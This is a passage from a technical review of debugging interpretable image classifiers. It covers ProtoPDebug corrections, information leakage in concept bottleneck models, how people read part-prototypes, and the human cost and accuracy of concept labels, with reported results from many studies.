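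ProtoPDebug's experiments also left out projection, a stage of the original ProtoPNet design. Bontempelli and colleagues found that it tended to move prototypes towards confounders, so they switched it off for all methods to avoid disadvantaging the ordinary ProtoPNet. Without projection, a prototype no longer corresponds exactly to a real image part, and the supervisor sees only its closest matches. Turning projection back on to get faithful pictures may bring back some of the confounders.

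New confounders can appear after each correction because the training images stay the same. After a correction forbids branches, the network may turn to the sea, which still predicts an albatross in those images. In both bird studies the number of background patches fell from round to round, but the losses do not guarantee this, so a supervisor who stops after one successful correction may leave the network with a different shortcut.

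A mistaken judgement can do more damage than a badly drawn mask. If a supervisor forbids a cut-out that shows a genuine part of the bird, the forgetting loss pushes every prototype of the class away from that part, and a general ban pushes away the prototypes of all classes. Requiring eight out of ten votes guards against one person's error but multiplies the work by ten. Unnecessary bans can also reduce accuracy. When Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) removed prototypes at random in a later test, reported in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, ProtoPDebug's accuracy fell as the number of removals grew.

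Supervisors could also corrupt a model on purpose by approving confounders or forbidding relevant features. Bontempelli and colleagues recommend giving only trusted people access to the debugger. This protects against malice, but not against mistakes by trusted laypeople, who cannot tell whether a shadow on a lung is a sign of disease.

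## Whether concepts and prototypes mean what people think, 2021 to 2026

A supervisor who rejects a prototype of water assumes that the network uses it to detect water, and one who approves the concept "grey wings" assumes that the concept's score depends on the wings. If the assumption is wrong, the supervisor may approve a shortcut or remove something useful. It can be wrong because the concept or prototype responds to more than its name or picture suggests, or because the supervisor misreads an accurate explanation.

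### How a concept score can carry other information

A hypothetical concept bottleneck model must tell gulls from pigeons using one concept, "grey wings". All the birds have grey wings, so the concept doesn't distinguish the two. However, every gull in the training images is on water and every pigeon is on land. Joint training can therefore teach the model to give the concept a value of 0.95 for birds on water and 0.85 for birds on land. Both are close to the correct value of 1, so the concept loss stays small, and the label predictor can separate the classes with the score 40 × (value − 0.9).

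| Image | Value of "grey wings" | Score for "gull" | Probability of "gull" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gull on water | 0.95 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Pigeon on land | 0.85 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Gull in a car park | 0.85 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Any of these birds, after a supervisor enters 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.98 |

The model misclassifies the gull in the car park, but a supervisor sees only that it has correctly detected grey wings. Leakage can therefore hide a shortcut from someone who reviews the concepts. It also undermines interventions, because entering exactly 1 for the concept makes the model predict "gull" for every bird, including the pigeon.

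*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses two terms from information theory to describe the problem. A representation is sufficient if it retains all the information about a concept, and minimal if it contains nothing else. The concept loss rewards a model for predicting the concept well but does not penalise extra information in the score.

### Leakage in trained models

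*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) tested for leakage using the knee X-rays on which Koh and colleagues had trained CBMs with ten concepts, but gave each model only one of the ten. For comparison, the paper also predicted arthritis severity from the correct value of the same concept.

| Predictor | Error with one concept | Error with all ten |
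|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM | 0.44 to 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential CBM | 0.56 to 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent CBM | 0.58 to 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Correct concept values | 0.59 to 0.80 | 0.16 |

With one concept, the joint CBMs did far better than is possible from the correct value of that concept alone, and almost as well as with all ten. Their single unit must therefore have carried other information about the knee. The other CBMs stayed close to that limit. Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended.

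Even independent training does not ensure that a score depends on the right part of the image. With both joint and independent training, saliency maps for bird classifiers highlighted the whole bird for the concept "wing pattern", and three kinds of map for "leg colour" all missed the leg. Margeloiu and colleagues cautioned that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks, but the result is plausible because species-level labels allow a network to predict leg colour from the species.

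Sequential training does not reliably prevent leakage either. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed all the fours and fives from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a concept predictor to detect those two digits. They then trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two concept scores. Since neither concept was present, the correct values could give no better than 50% accuracy, but the model reached 69%.

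The concept predictor was trained without the odd and even labels, so its training did not reward encoding them. The information leaked because a predicted probability depends on how far an image is from the boundary between "four" and "not four". One digit may look slightly more like a four than another, and the label predictor can use such small differences.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested whether adding an unnamed unit would stop the named units from encoding extra information. They generated data from three independent numbers and defined a concept for each that was true if the number was positive. The task was to predict whether at least two were positive. A joint CBM with only two of the concepts reached an AUROC of 0.999, while a network given the correct values of those two reached 0.875. The CBM's two units also encoded information about the missing concept, which could be predicted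 from each with an AUROC of about 0.75. Adding an unnamed third unit did not solve the problem, because that unit did not consistently learn the missing concept.

Another technique, concept whitening, trains the units to be uncorrelated. It also failed to prevent leakage in their test, because uncorrelated values can still depend on each other in nonlinear ways.

Leakage can still be a useful warning. If a label predictor does much better with probabilities than with yes-or-no values, the list of concepts may be irrelevant to the task or too coarse. Mahinpei and colleagues then recommend asking an expert to refine the list. In the invented example, someone who noticed that "grey wings" was unexpectedly good at identifying gulls would have a reason to investigate.

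### Yes-or-no concepts and a side-channel

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) starts from a hard CBM, whose label predictor accepts only yes-or-no concept values. The predictor trains on the correct values, so it never learns to decode small differences between predicted probabilities. To classify a new image, the model samples many sets of yes-or-no values from the predicted probabilities, predicts the class from each set and averages the results.

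A hard CBM with the single concept "grey wings" could not tell a gull from a pigeon at all. This is the honest result, but it shows why hard CBMs tend to be less accurate when the concepts are insufficient. They also lose accuracy because they predict each concept separately and may combine concepts that exclude each other, such as fur and scales. Havasi and colleagues address these two problems with two additions:

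- An autoregressive concept predictor predicts the concepts one after another, using the image and the values it has already chosen. Once it has chosen "fur", it can rule out "scales".
- A side-channel adds unnamed yes-or-no units (100 for the bird photographs) that can learn whatever the named concepts leave out.

The table shows results on CUB without the side-channel. A soft CBM passes probabilities to the label predictor, and λ is the weight of the concept loss in joint training.

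| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

With λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues had chosen for birds, the joint model identified the species of 82.1% of the birds but almost never predicted all 112 concepts correctly. That is a strict test, but the autoregressive model met it far more often and was almost as accurate on species. The species-level concept labels may explain part of this advantage, because the first few concepts can reveal the species, which determines the rest.

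Correcting concepts improved the hard models but made the soft sequential and joint models worse, because each correction erased the leaked information. Hard concepts therefore help most with interventions, and less when a supervisor wants to know why a concept received its value. For example, a concept predictor that has learned to use water as a sign of webbed feet will still do so if its output is rounded to "yes".

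The side-channel restored the accuracy that hard CBMs lost when the researchers withheld some of the concepts, and interventions still worked. But a confounder such as water can enter the side-channel, where it has no name for a supervisor to reject. Havasi and colleagues provide two partial safeguards. The program can make predictions without the side-channel, by estimating its values from the named concepts alone. It can also compute a completeness score,

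C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

where I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The score is the share of the available information about the class y that the concepts c supply, compared with the concepts and the image x together. A score well below 1 tells the supervisor that the named concepts leave out a lot, but not whether the missing information is a genuine property of the bird or its background.

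The autoregressive model also takes longer to train, about five times as long as a soft CBM on birds, judging by the reported times per pass and numbers of passes. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues instead keep soft values and report that Monte-Carlo dropout, which runs a network repeatedly with random units switched off, gives concept predictions without leaked information.

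### Measuring leakage

Several recent measures compare a concept's predicted value ĉ with its correct value c. The amount of leakage about the class y is

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)

If half of the training birds in the invented example are gulls, the correct value of "grey wings" gives no information about the class. The predicted value identifies the class exactly, so one bit of information has leaked. The same comparison between two concepts shows whether the score for one contains too much information about the other.

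*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average class leakage of 0.052 for an ordinary CBM, 0.098 for CEM, which represents concepts as vectors, and 0.108 for ProbCBM, a probabilistic version. Another design, ECBM, scored 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image instead of from its concepts. A supervisor who chose the model with the least measured leakage would therefore get one whose concepts do not determine its predictions. The figures come from one training run per design, so small differences are unreliable.

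*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test for leakage. The test ranks concepts by how strongly their correct values correlate with the class, and starts with the weakest. If a few nearly irrelevant concepts predict the class much better with predicted values than with correct ones, their predicted values leak information about the class. In one example, the score for "young" encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict that the person is male.

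All of these measures need correct concept labels for comparison, and mutual information is hard to estimate when a concept is a long vector. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the stability of their measure depended on which classifier they used for the estimate, and they tested it mainly on synthetic data. The measures are also limited for debugging, because a high score shows that a unit carries extra information but doesn't identify it. The supervisor would still have to discover that the extra information in "grey wings" is about water.

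### Whether some leakage is necessary

Removing all leakage may make a model too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that real lists of concepts are usually incomplete, so the label predictor needs some other information about the image. He calls leakage benign if it both supplies what the concepts leave out and stays separate from the part of the representation that changes when a supervisor corrects a concept.

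To encourage this, he adds to the training loss the class loss computed after the program has set every known concept to its correct value. This penalizes the label predictor for errors that remain after a supervisor intervenes, which pushes it to use the corrected values. On CUB with only 22 of the 112 concepts, he compares an independent CBM with a hybrid that has 500 additional unnamed units.

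| | Independent CBM | Hybrid with the added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Species right | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Average AUROC for the concepts | 0.939 | 0.937 |

The hybrid was much more accurate, predicted the concepts about as well, and improved when the program corrected its concept predictions. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five units with the largest weights in the two models. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, about as many as in two independent CBMs trained from different random starting points (4.45). Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.01. He sees no reason, based on common measures, to call the hybrid less interpretable.

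This is good evidence that leakage and interventions can coexist, but it does not show that a supervisor can debug the hybrid. The extra accuracy of about 26 percentage points comes with 500 unnamed units. Even if each has a small weight, together they can make the model depend strongly on the background. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage may make shortcuts easier to learn, but sets this concern aside because shortcuts affect neural networks in general. For someone trying to remove a shortcut, it is the main concern. A model with benign leakage may suit a doctor who wants to correct one diagnosis, but a supervisor who wants to rule out a confounder would do better with a complete list of concepts and no leakage.

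### When similar to the network is not similar to the eye

Part-prototype networks have no concept names that could mislead a supervisor, but Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) argue in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that ProtoPNet's explanations make sense only if the patches the network scores as similar are the same ones a person sees as similar. They used photographs from CUB to test whether patches that look similar to a person also score as similar in the network, and the reverse.

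In the first experiment, they looked for patches that the network scores as similar but people do not see as similar. They added noise to correctly classified bird images, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a 0–255 scale, which people cannot see. An algorithm chose the noise to move a prototype's best match to another part of the image. In one case, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach more strongly than it had matched the head, although the network still predicted the right species. The attack succeeded for at least one of the five most active prototypes in 99.5% of the 200 test images with one backbone and 93.0% with another.

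Such noise does not arise by accident, so this result mainly concerns supervisors who review images that someone may have manipulated. Training on images with similar noise reduced the success rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs by about 20 percentage points.

The second experiment is more relevant to everyday debugging. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 randomly chosen species as low-quality JPEG files and left the other 100 species alone. This could happen by accident if photographs of different species came from different websites. The compression is barely visible, but the networks relied on it:

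| Backbone | Test images compressed like the training images | Original test images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The similarity between a prototype and a test image often dropped sharply when the researchers removed the compression, even though the two versions of the image looked almost the same. This can make judgements on whole prototypes unreliable. A supervisor would see heads and wings and approve them all, leaving the network's reliance on compression in place. Rejecting the prototypes would not help either, because the network would lose genuine bird parts and could still detect the compression in other patches.

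When Hoffmann and colleagues instead compressed training images of all species at random, the networks were 75% to 78% accurate on both sets of test images. The similarities also became more stable, though not completely stable. This remedy is easy to apply, but someone has to suspect compression first, and inspecting the prototypes doesn't reveal it.

The highlighted area can also mislead, because each vector in the backbone's grid may depend on pixels well outside its own cell. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) point out in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* that ProtoPNet's rectangles add another error. If a prototype responds to water on both sides of a gull, the smallest rectangle around both areas also contains the gull, and a supervisor may approve the prototype as a bird part. Davoodi and colleagues instead outlined the areas with more than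 70% activation.

Inaccurate highlighting also affects methods that use the highlighted area as feedback. In ProtoPDebug, for example, if a cut-out misses the pixels that caused the activation, the penalty may push prototypes away from the wrong visual feature.

### Concepts tied to pictures

A concept has a name but no picture, and a prototype has a picture but no name. The model proposed in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* gives each prototype both. It classifies an image as follows:

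1. A segmentation network cuts the image into parts and hides everything outside each part.
2. The model compares each part with its prototypes and assigns most of the probability to the most similar ones.
3. Each prototype has a list of concepts, such as "blond hair" and "bangs", and the part takes its concepts from the prototypes it matches.
4. The model rounds the concept values to yes or no, which limits leakage, and predicts the class from them.

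A table shows the supervisor each prototype's picture next to its list of concepts. If the picture shows only water but the list includes "webbed feet", the supervisor can change the list or delete the prototype. This fault would remain hidden in an ordinary CBM.

Two training steps make the prototype images more trustworthy. The model turns each prototype into an image and computes the prototype's vector from that image, so the vector cannot contain information that the image lacks. Halfway through training, the model also replaces each prototype with the closest part of a real image.

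To test corrections, the researchers mislabelled 30% of the threes as ones and 30% of the fours as eights in a training set of coloured digits, so some prototypes learned the wrong concept. Deleting those prototypes raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their concepts raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Each correction changed one row of a table and applied to every image.

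The model was slightly less accurate than the alternatives. On birds, its species accuracy was 63.4%, compared with 63.6% for a CBM and 64.5% for an ordinary network. On celebrity faces, its concept accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 81.3% for the CBM.

The bird test provides little evidence about confounders in the background, however, because the researchers skipped the segmentation and treated each photograph as a single part, so a prototype stands for a whole scene, including the water. They also trained the models on features from another network instead of on the photographs. Even with segmentation, the model compares vectors, so the gap that Hoffmann and colleagues found between network and human similarity could persist. Compression marks in a picture, for example, are not necessarily visible to a person. The researchers ran no user study, so it is also unknown how reliably people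 would find wrong rows in a table of 350 prototypes, the number used for birds.

### How people read prototypes

HIVE, a framework from 2022, was an early attempt to test this kind of explanation on people. It asks participants to rate the similarity between prototypes and image parts and to work out which class a model predicted. Davoodi and colleagues criticise it for covering only two part-prototype networks and one dataset, for relying on fine-grained ratings that people may interpret differently, and for hiding the activation values from participants.

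Their own study used simpler choices. They trained six part-prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and a small set of cats, dogs and related animals. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, required them to pass a qualification test, and excluded those who failed hidden check questions.

In the first task, participants saw two prototypes and said whether one, both or neither showed only a relevant part of the subject. In the second, they saw two pairs of images, each made up of a prototype and the area it matched in a new photograph, and said which pairs showed similar things. In the third, they saw the ten most active prototypes for a photograph, with their activations and class numbers, and guessed the network's prediction.

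| Network | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Prediction guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |

The low similarity figures are the most serious problem for debugging. Davoodi and colleagues showed participants the prototypes that mattered most for each prediction, but participants judged fewer than half of the matches to be similar. The same kind of multiple-choice question gave acceptance rates of up to 95% for prototypes, so the format alone is unlikely to explain the low figures. A supervisor who judges a prototype by its original picture may therefore have little idea what it detects in other photographs. Showing several images that activate the prototype,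 as ProtoPDebug does, gives the supervisor a better chance of noticing what it detects.

The acceptance rates are harder to apply to debugging. Participants were supposed to reject patches of background, so a clear picture of water counted as a bad prototype. But a supervisor looking for confounders would find that picture more useful than a vague patch that mixes water and wing. A network can therefore score well because it has few background prototypes, even if it is no easier to correct when it does learn one.

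The third task shows that people can guess a prediction without understanding the pictures. Participants could see the class numbers and activations, so they could often find the class with the most support by counting and comparing. This probably explains how they guessed 96.0% of ProtoPNet's predictions even though they judged only 40.4% of its matches to be similar.

The researchers also included only photographs for which the ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the network's original prediction. For ProtoPool, this was true of just 12% of predictions on birds, and using 100 of its 202 prototypes raised the share to only 39%. Someone who debugs such a network by checking its ten most active prototypes would usually miss much of what determines the prediction.

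### The order in which people see errors

Supervisors may also give worse corrections because of what they saw earlier in a session. They may stop checking a model carefully if it starts well, or distrust its correct explanations if it starts badly. Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction*, tested this with 713 people in two experiments. Earlier studies had given conflicting results, and in one that found order effects, participants could not correct the model.

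Participants saw blurred photographs, each with one face and a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found it. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it to the face. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could control when the box was wrong.

In the first experiment, 359 participants each checked 40 images. Overall, 60% of the boxes were correct in every group, but the share rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for the third. Feedback accuracy was the share of the correct face area that a participant's final box covered, and the group averages were 0.76, 0.76 and 0.75.

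The order of the errors had one small effect on how far participants followed the model. When the model's box was wrong and the image was difficult, participants' final boxes overlapped with the model's by 0.19 on average if most errors had come early, compared with 0.24 in the other two groups. Early errors made people slightly more sceptical, which helped in these cases.

In the second experiment, 354 people completed two sessions of 40 images and were told that the model had been updated in between. In the first session, the boxes were right 40%, 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. The second session was the same for everyone, and feedback accuracy was 0.78 in all three groups. The first session had no significant effect on how much people agreed with the model in the second. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear of an update.

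These results are reassuring for methods that ask for corrections one image at a time, and developers can reduce any remaining effect by randomising image order. Image difficulty mattered much more. In the first experiment, feedback accuracy fell from 0.88 on easy images to 0.62 on difficult ones. A program that selects the most uncertain images for review could therefore collect worse corrections because those images are hard for people too.

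The task was a form of pixel-level feedback, and everyone knows what a face looks like. Participants did not have to decide whether a named concept was relevant or what a prototype represented. The order of errors may have a different effect on supervisors who do have to make these judgements.

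## What it costs to identify concepts, 2020 to 2026

A supervisor can reject water as a sign of a gull only if the model has a recognisable unit for water. Getting to that point takes four kinds of human work. People choose the vocabulary (the list of concepts), label which concepts each training image shows, draw masks for pixel-level feedback, and judge after training whether the concepts or prototypes are acceptable.

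Most of the work of identifying concepts comes before training in a concept bottleneck model (CBM) and after training in ProtoPNet. Knab and colleagues treat choosing concepts and detecting them in images as separate problems, and note that the fully labelled datasets early CBMs relied on are rare in practice. The choice of concepts also affects the later work, because the list has to be complete enough for the task but short enough for people to inspect.

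### How the CUB birds got their concepts

Wah, Branson and colleagues built CUB, described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, from 11,788 Flickr photographs. They took its vocabulary from a bird identification website: 28 groups of attributes with 312 options in total, including 15 for belly colour. A single Mechanical Turk worker answered the 28 questions for each photograph. For the positions of 15 body parts, the researchers used the median of five workers' answers, which reduced the effect of any one person's mistake.

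The attribute labels were less reliable because each came from one person. Koh and colleagues point out that the workers were not bird experts and that some options overlap, so one worker might call a belly red and another rufous (reddish brown). Taking a majority vote within each species settles such disagreements, but it also removes real differences between birds of the same species. If only the males have a red patch and they appear in a third of the species' photographs, the vote marks the patch as absent in every photograph. Shin and colleagues warn that this kind of voting can make a model less fair in some cases.

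Judging all 312 attributes in each of the 5,994 training photographs takes 1,870,128 labels. Labelling each of the 200 species once takes only 62,400, about 30 times fewer, and adding more photographs doesn't increase that number. Koh and colleagues computed the species labels from the image labels, so they did not save this work, but a person with a field guide could fill in the species table directly. This shortcut requires members of a class to share the same concepts. That holds fairly well for crows, which have black wings, but two patients with the same grade of arthritis can have different signs of it.

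### Hours of work for labels, masks and judgements

In the human study of ProtoPDebug, the network had ten prototypes for the five species under review. If a supervisor looks at five images per prototype and needs 6 seconds per image, one round takes 10 × 5 × 6 = 300 seconds, or 5 minutes. Ten supervisors need 50 person-minutes.

A prototype can activate in several separate areas of an image. Bontempelli and colleagues showed each area as its own patch, which made 249 patches over three rounds. At 6 seconds per patch, one person would need 25 minutes to judge them all, and ten judgements per patch would take 4.2 hours. In the study, each round had ten new participants who spent between 9 and 15 minutes each, so the thirty people spent between 4.5 and 7.5 hours in total.

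*Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation* (2021) reports that outlining one object in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, takes an average of 79.2 seconds, and drawing a rectangle around it takes 7 seconds. The five bird species had 150 training photographs in total, so one person would need about 3.3 hours to outline every bird. A single supervisor judging patches is therefore about eight times faster, but the thirty participants together spent more time than one person would have needed to outline all the birds. They agreed 96% of the time, so most of the extra votes changed nothing. Asking two people, and bringing in others only when they disagree, would take less time.

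The next table extends these estimates to the whole CUB training set, assuming 0.7 seconds per attribute label, the same rate as for interventions. The estimate for faster masks is based on Benenson, Popov and Ferrari (2019), in which annotators working with a segmentation model produced masks three times as fast as by drawing polygons.

| Task | Items | Seconds per item | Hours for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
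| Label all attributes in every photograph | 1,870,128 | 0.7 | 364 |
| Label all attributes for every species | 62,400 | 0.7 | 12 |
| Outline every bird by hand | 5,994 | 79.2 | 132 |
| Outline every bird with a segmentation model | 5,994 | 26.4 | 44 |
| Draw a rectangle around every bird | 5,994 | 7 | 12 |
| Judge 2,000 prototypes once, on five images each | 10,000 | 6 | 17 |

These figures are rough, because the times come from different tasks and a single bird may be easier to outline than an object in a crowded street. Still, they suggest that judging prototypes is not always faster, since three rounds on a full-size ProtoPNet would take 50 hours, slightly more than outlining every bird with software help. The stronger argument for concept-level feedback is that it can work better. In the test with coloured squares, three cut-outs removed the shortcut, while masks on all the training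 images did not.

Better questions could also make judgements faster. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that annotators gave 11 responses about an object in 16.5 to 21.1 seconds, or less than 2 seconds each. At that speed, 11 votes on each of the 10,000 prototype images would take 46 to 59 hours instead of 183. People may not be able to judge a highlighted patch that quickly.

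Estimates in person-hours leave out wages. Bontempelli and colleagues paid laypeople an hourly fee and a bonus, but an hour of a radiologist's time costs far more, and laypeople can help least with medical images. The estimates also leave out the wait while the network retrains and the computing time for each edit.

Another omission is how long the work remains useful. Masks and concept labels describe the images, so engineers can reuse them with a different network. A judgement on a prototype applies only to one trained network, so someone has to inspect the new prototypes after every retraining, although the cut-outs a supervisor has already forbidden can be reused.

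### What wrong labels do

Cheaper labels are risky if they are less accurate. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) measured the harm from inaccurate labels by flipping each concept label in the training data between present and absent with a fixed probability. They used CUB and AwA2, a collection of animal photographs.

| Labels flipped | Concepts right, birds | Species right, birds | Species right after correcting all concepts | Class right, AwA2 |
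|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% | 86.5% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.4% | 95.7% | 82.3% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% | 41.9% |

Concept accuracy on CUB reveals little of the damage done by wrong labels. With 40% of labels flipped, the model still got 85.4% of the concepts right but almost never identified the species. One reason is that many concepts are rare. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 birds have a concept. Flipping 20% of the labels leaves 40 of these birds labelled correctly but wrongly labels 190 others as having the concept, so only 17% of the "present" labels are right. A model can score well on such a concept by nearly always predicting "absent", even though the few birds that have the concept are the ones it helps to identify.

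The damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66.5% on these concepts and 99.0% on the rest. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all among the vulnerable 23%.

Interventions recover only part of the accuracy lost to noisy labels. With 40% of labels flipped, a model whose concepts were all corrected by hand was still less accurate than a cleanly trained model with no corrections. The label predictor had put large weights on irrelevant concepts, so it made errors even when the concept values were right. Models trained on noisy labels also lost more accuracy than cleanly trained ones when a simulated supervisor entered wrong values.

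Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for parameters where small changes barely affect the loss. It raised species accuracy from 50.4% to 54.2% with 20% of labels flipped and from 4.0% to 5.0% with 40% flipped. It helped slightly more on clean labels, raising accuracy from 74.3% to 79.0%, so it seems to improve training in general rather than specifically correct for bad labels. Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, found that mislabelled concepts cut performance by as much as 25%. They replaced the usual concept loss with one less sensitive to wrong labels, which did better on three datasets, with and without added errors.

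Randomly flipping labels is a useful test, but real labelling errors often follow a pattern, which makes them harder to notice. For example, Saralajew and colleagues found that CUB's species-level labels agree with the workers' answers in only about 84% of cases even when the workers were certain, compared with 82% overall, so careless answers explain little of the mismatch.

Saralajew and colleagues tested what a model learns from such labels. They built one that computes each concept score from a single 33 × 33 pixel patch, then checked whether the highest-scoring patch was near the correct part of the bird.

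| Training labels | Head concepts near the head | Body concepts near the body |
|---|---|---|
| One set per species | 80% | 18% |
| One set per photograph | 59% | 46% |

With species-level labels, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mainly from the head. The head is the best clue to the species, and the species determines every label. This error doesn't lower the measured concept accuracy, because species determines the test labels too. A model could predict the labels just as well from a background tied to the species, as in TravelingBirds.

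Labels for each photograph solve only part of the problem. With them, only 8% of tail concepts and 4% of leg concepts had their highest score near the right part. An ordinary CBM trained on them reached 58.2% species accuracy, compared with 72.6% with species-level labels. The more expensive per-photograph labels improved where the model located concepts but contained more random mistakes. Getting both better locations and higher accuracy would probably require several answers per photograph.

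### Asking for fewer labels

People can save time by labelling only some of the images. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) applies a common technique in which a model labels some of the remaining images and adds them to its own training data. However, a model that has learned to recognise webbed feet from the presence of water can repeat that mistake in the new labels.

*Concepts Worth Having* (2026) starts with labels from a vision-language model and then has people correct a small number of them. On CelebA, with 39 concepts per face, labelling 60 random images takes 2,340 answers. People can instead label only the 2,340 values the model is least certain of, out of 3,705 in 95 images, and skip those it probably has right.

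As with interventions, asking only about uncertain values misses confident mistakes, such as the one about the gull's webbed feet. Including some random questions would require more answers, but it would give the supervisor a chance to find such errors.

### Letting models choose and label the concepts

Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) removed the human annotator altogether with label-free CBMs. The method works as follows:

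1. A language model lists features that help to identify each class, and a program filters out unsuitable answers.
2. CLIP, a vision-language model, turns each training image and each concept phrase into a vector. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors, (v · t)/(‖v‖ ‖t‖), measures how well the phrase fits the image.
3. Training adjusts the concept predictor until its outputs reproduce these similarities.
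4. The final layer learns to predict the class from the concept scores. A penalty sets most of its weights to zero, so that each class depends on few concepts.

CLIP scores the whole photograph, so if captions that mention webbed feet usually accompany pictures of water, it may score "webbed feet" higher for a gull at sea than for the same gull in a car park. The new model will then copy that difference.

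VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues (2024), asks for evidence of where a concept is:

1. A language model proposes the vocabulary, as before.
2. Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects from a text description, searches the training images for each concept. It draws a box around each match, and a program discards the poor matches.
3. The concept predictor trains on the resulting yes-or-no labels. The training set can also include cut-outs of the boxes, so that the predictor sees the concept with less of its background.
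4. The final layer trains on the concept scores, again with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero.

The boxes make this method easier to check, because a supervisor can see whether the one for "webbed feet" contains feet or water.

### How good the automatic labels are

Debole and colleagues compared such labels with expert ones in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*. They gave every method the same expert vocabulary, so the test measured labelling rather than the choice of concepts. The table shows precision and recall for three automatic annotators, including LLaVA, a vision-language model that answered yes-or-no questions about each image.

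| Annotator | Computer-drawn shapes | Faces (CelebA) | Birds (CUB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

All three did badly on the shapes, even though the concepts in those images, such as colour, are simple. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial scenes were too different from the models' training images. A hospital with unusual scanners could have the same problem, so a model that labels ordinary photographs well may not label specialist images well.

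Grounding DINO's scores on birds, 0.97 and 0.90, seem too high. If the reference labels were the usual species-level ones, they mark many parts that the photograph does not show, and the human workers agreed with them only 82% of the time. The measures differ, but an annotator that labeled only visible parts should have trouble scoring that high. Grounding DINO's labels may reflect the species rather than what is visible, in which case they would repeat the errors that led concept scores to depend on the head.

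Debole and colleagues then trained CBMs on the different labels. Each cell below gives the class F1, followed by a score for how well the model predicted the concepts.

| Model | Shapes | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBM with expert labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

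The label-free CBM predicted the class about as well as the model with expert labels, or better, on all three datasets, but its concepts were much worse. Debole and colleagues describe the concept score as an AUROC, for which random guessing would give 0.5. So many models scored below 0.5, which is hard to explain, that the absolute values are doubtful. The gaps between models are still large enough to matter.

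On faces, the worse concepts also leaked more. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage was 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.53 for the label-free CBM, compared with 0.41 with expert labels. On birds, the two models with automatic labels leaked less (0.02 and 0.01) than the one with expert labels (0.10).

The annotator models in this test are small by current standards. Debole and colleagues expected larger models to label better but need more computation. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) still describes labelling every image for every concept as too expensive, and labels up to about 1,000 images per concept instead.

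### From labelling to checking

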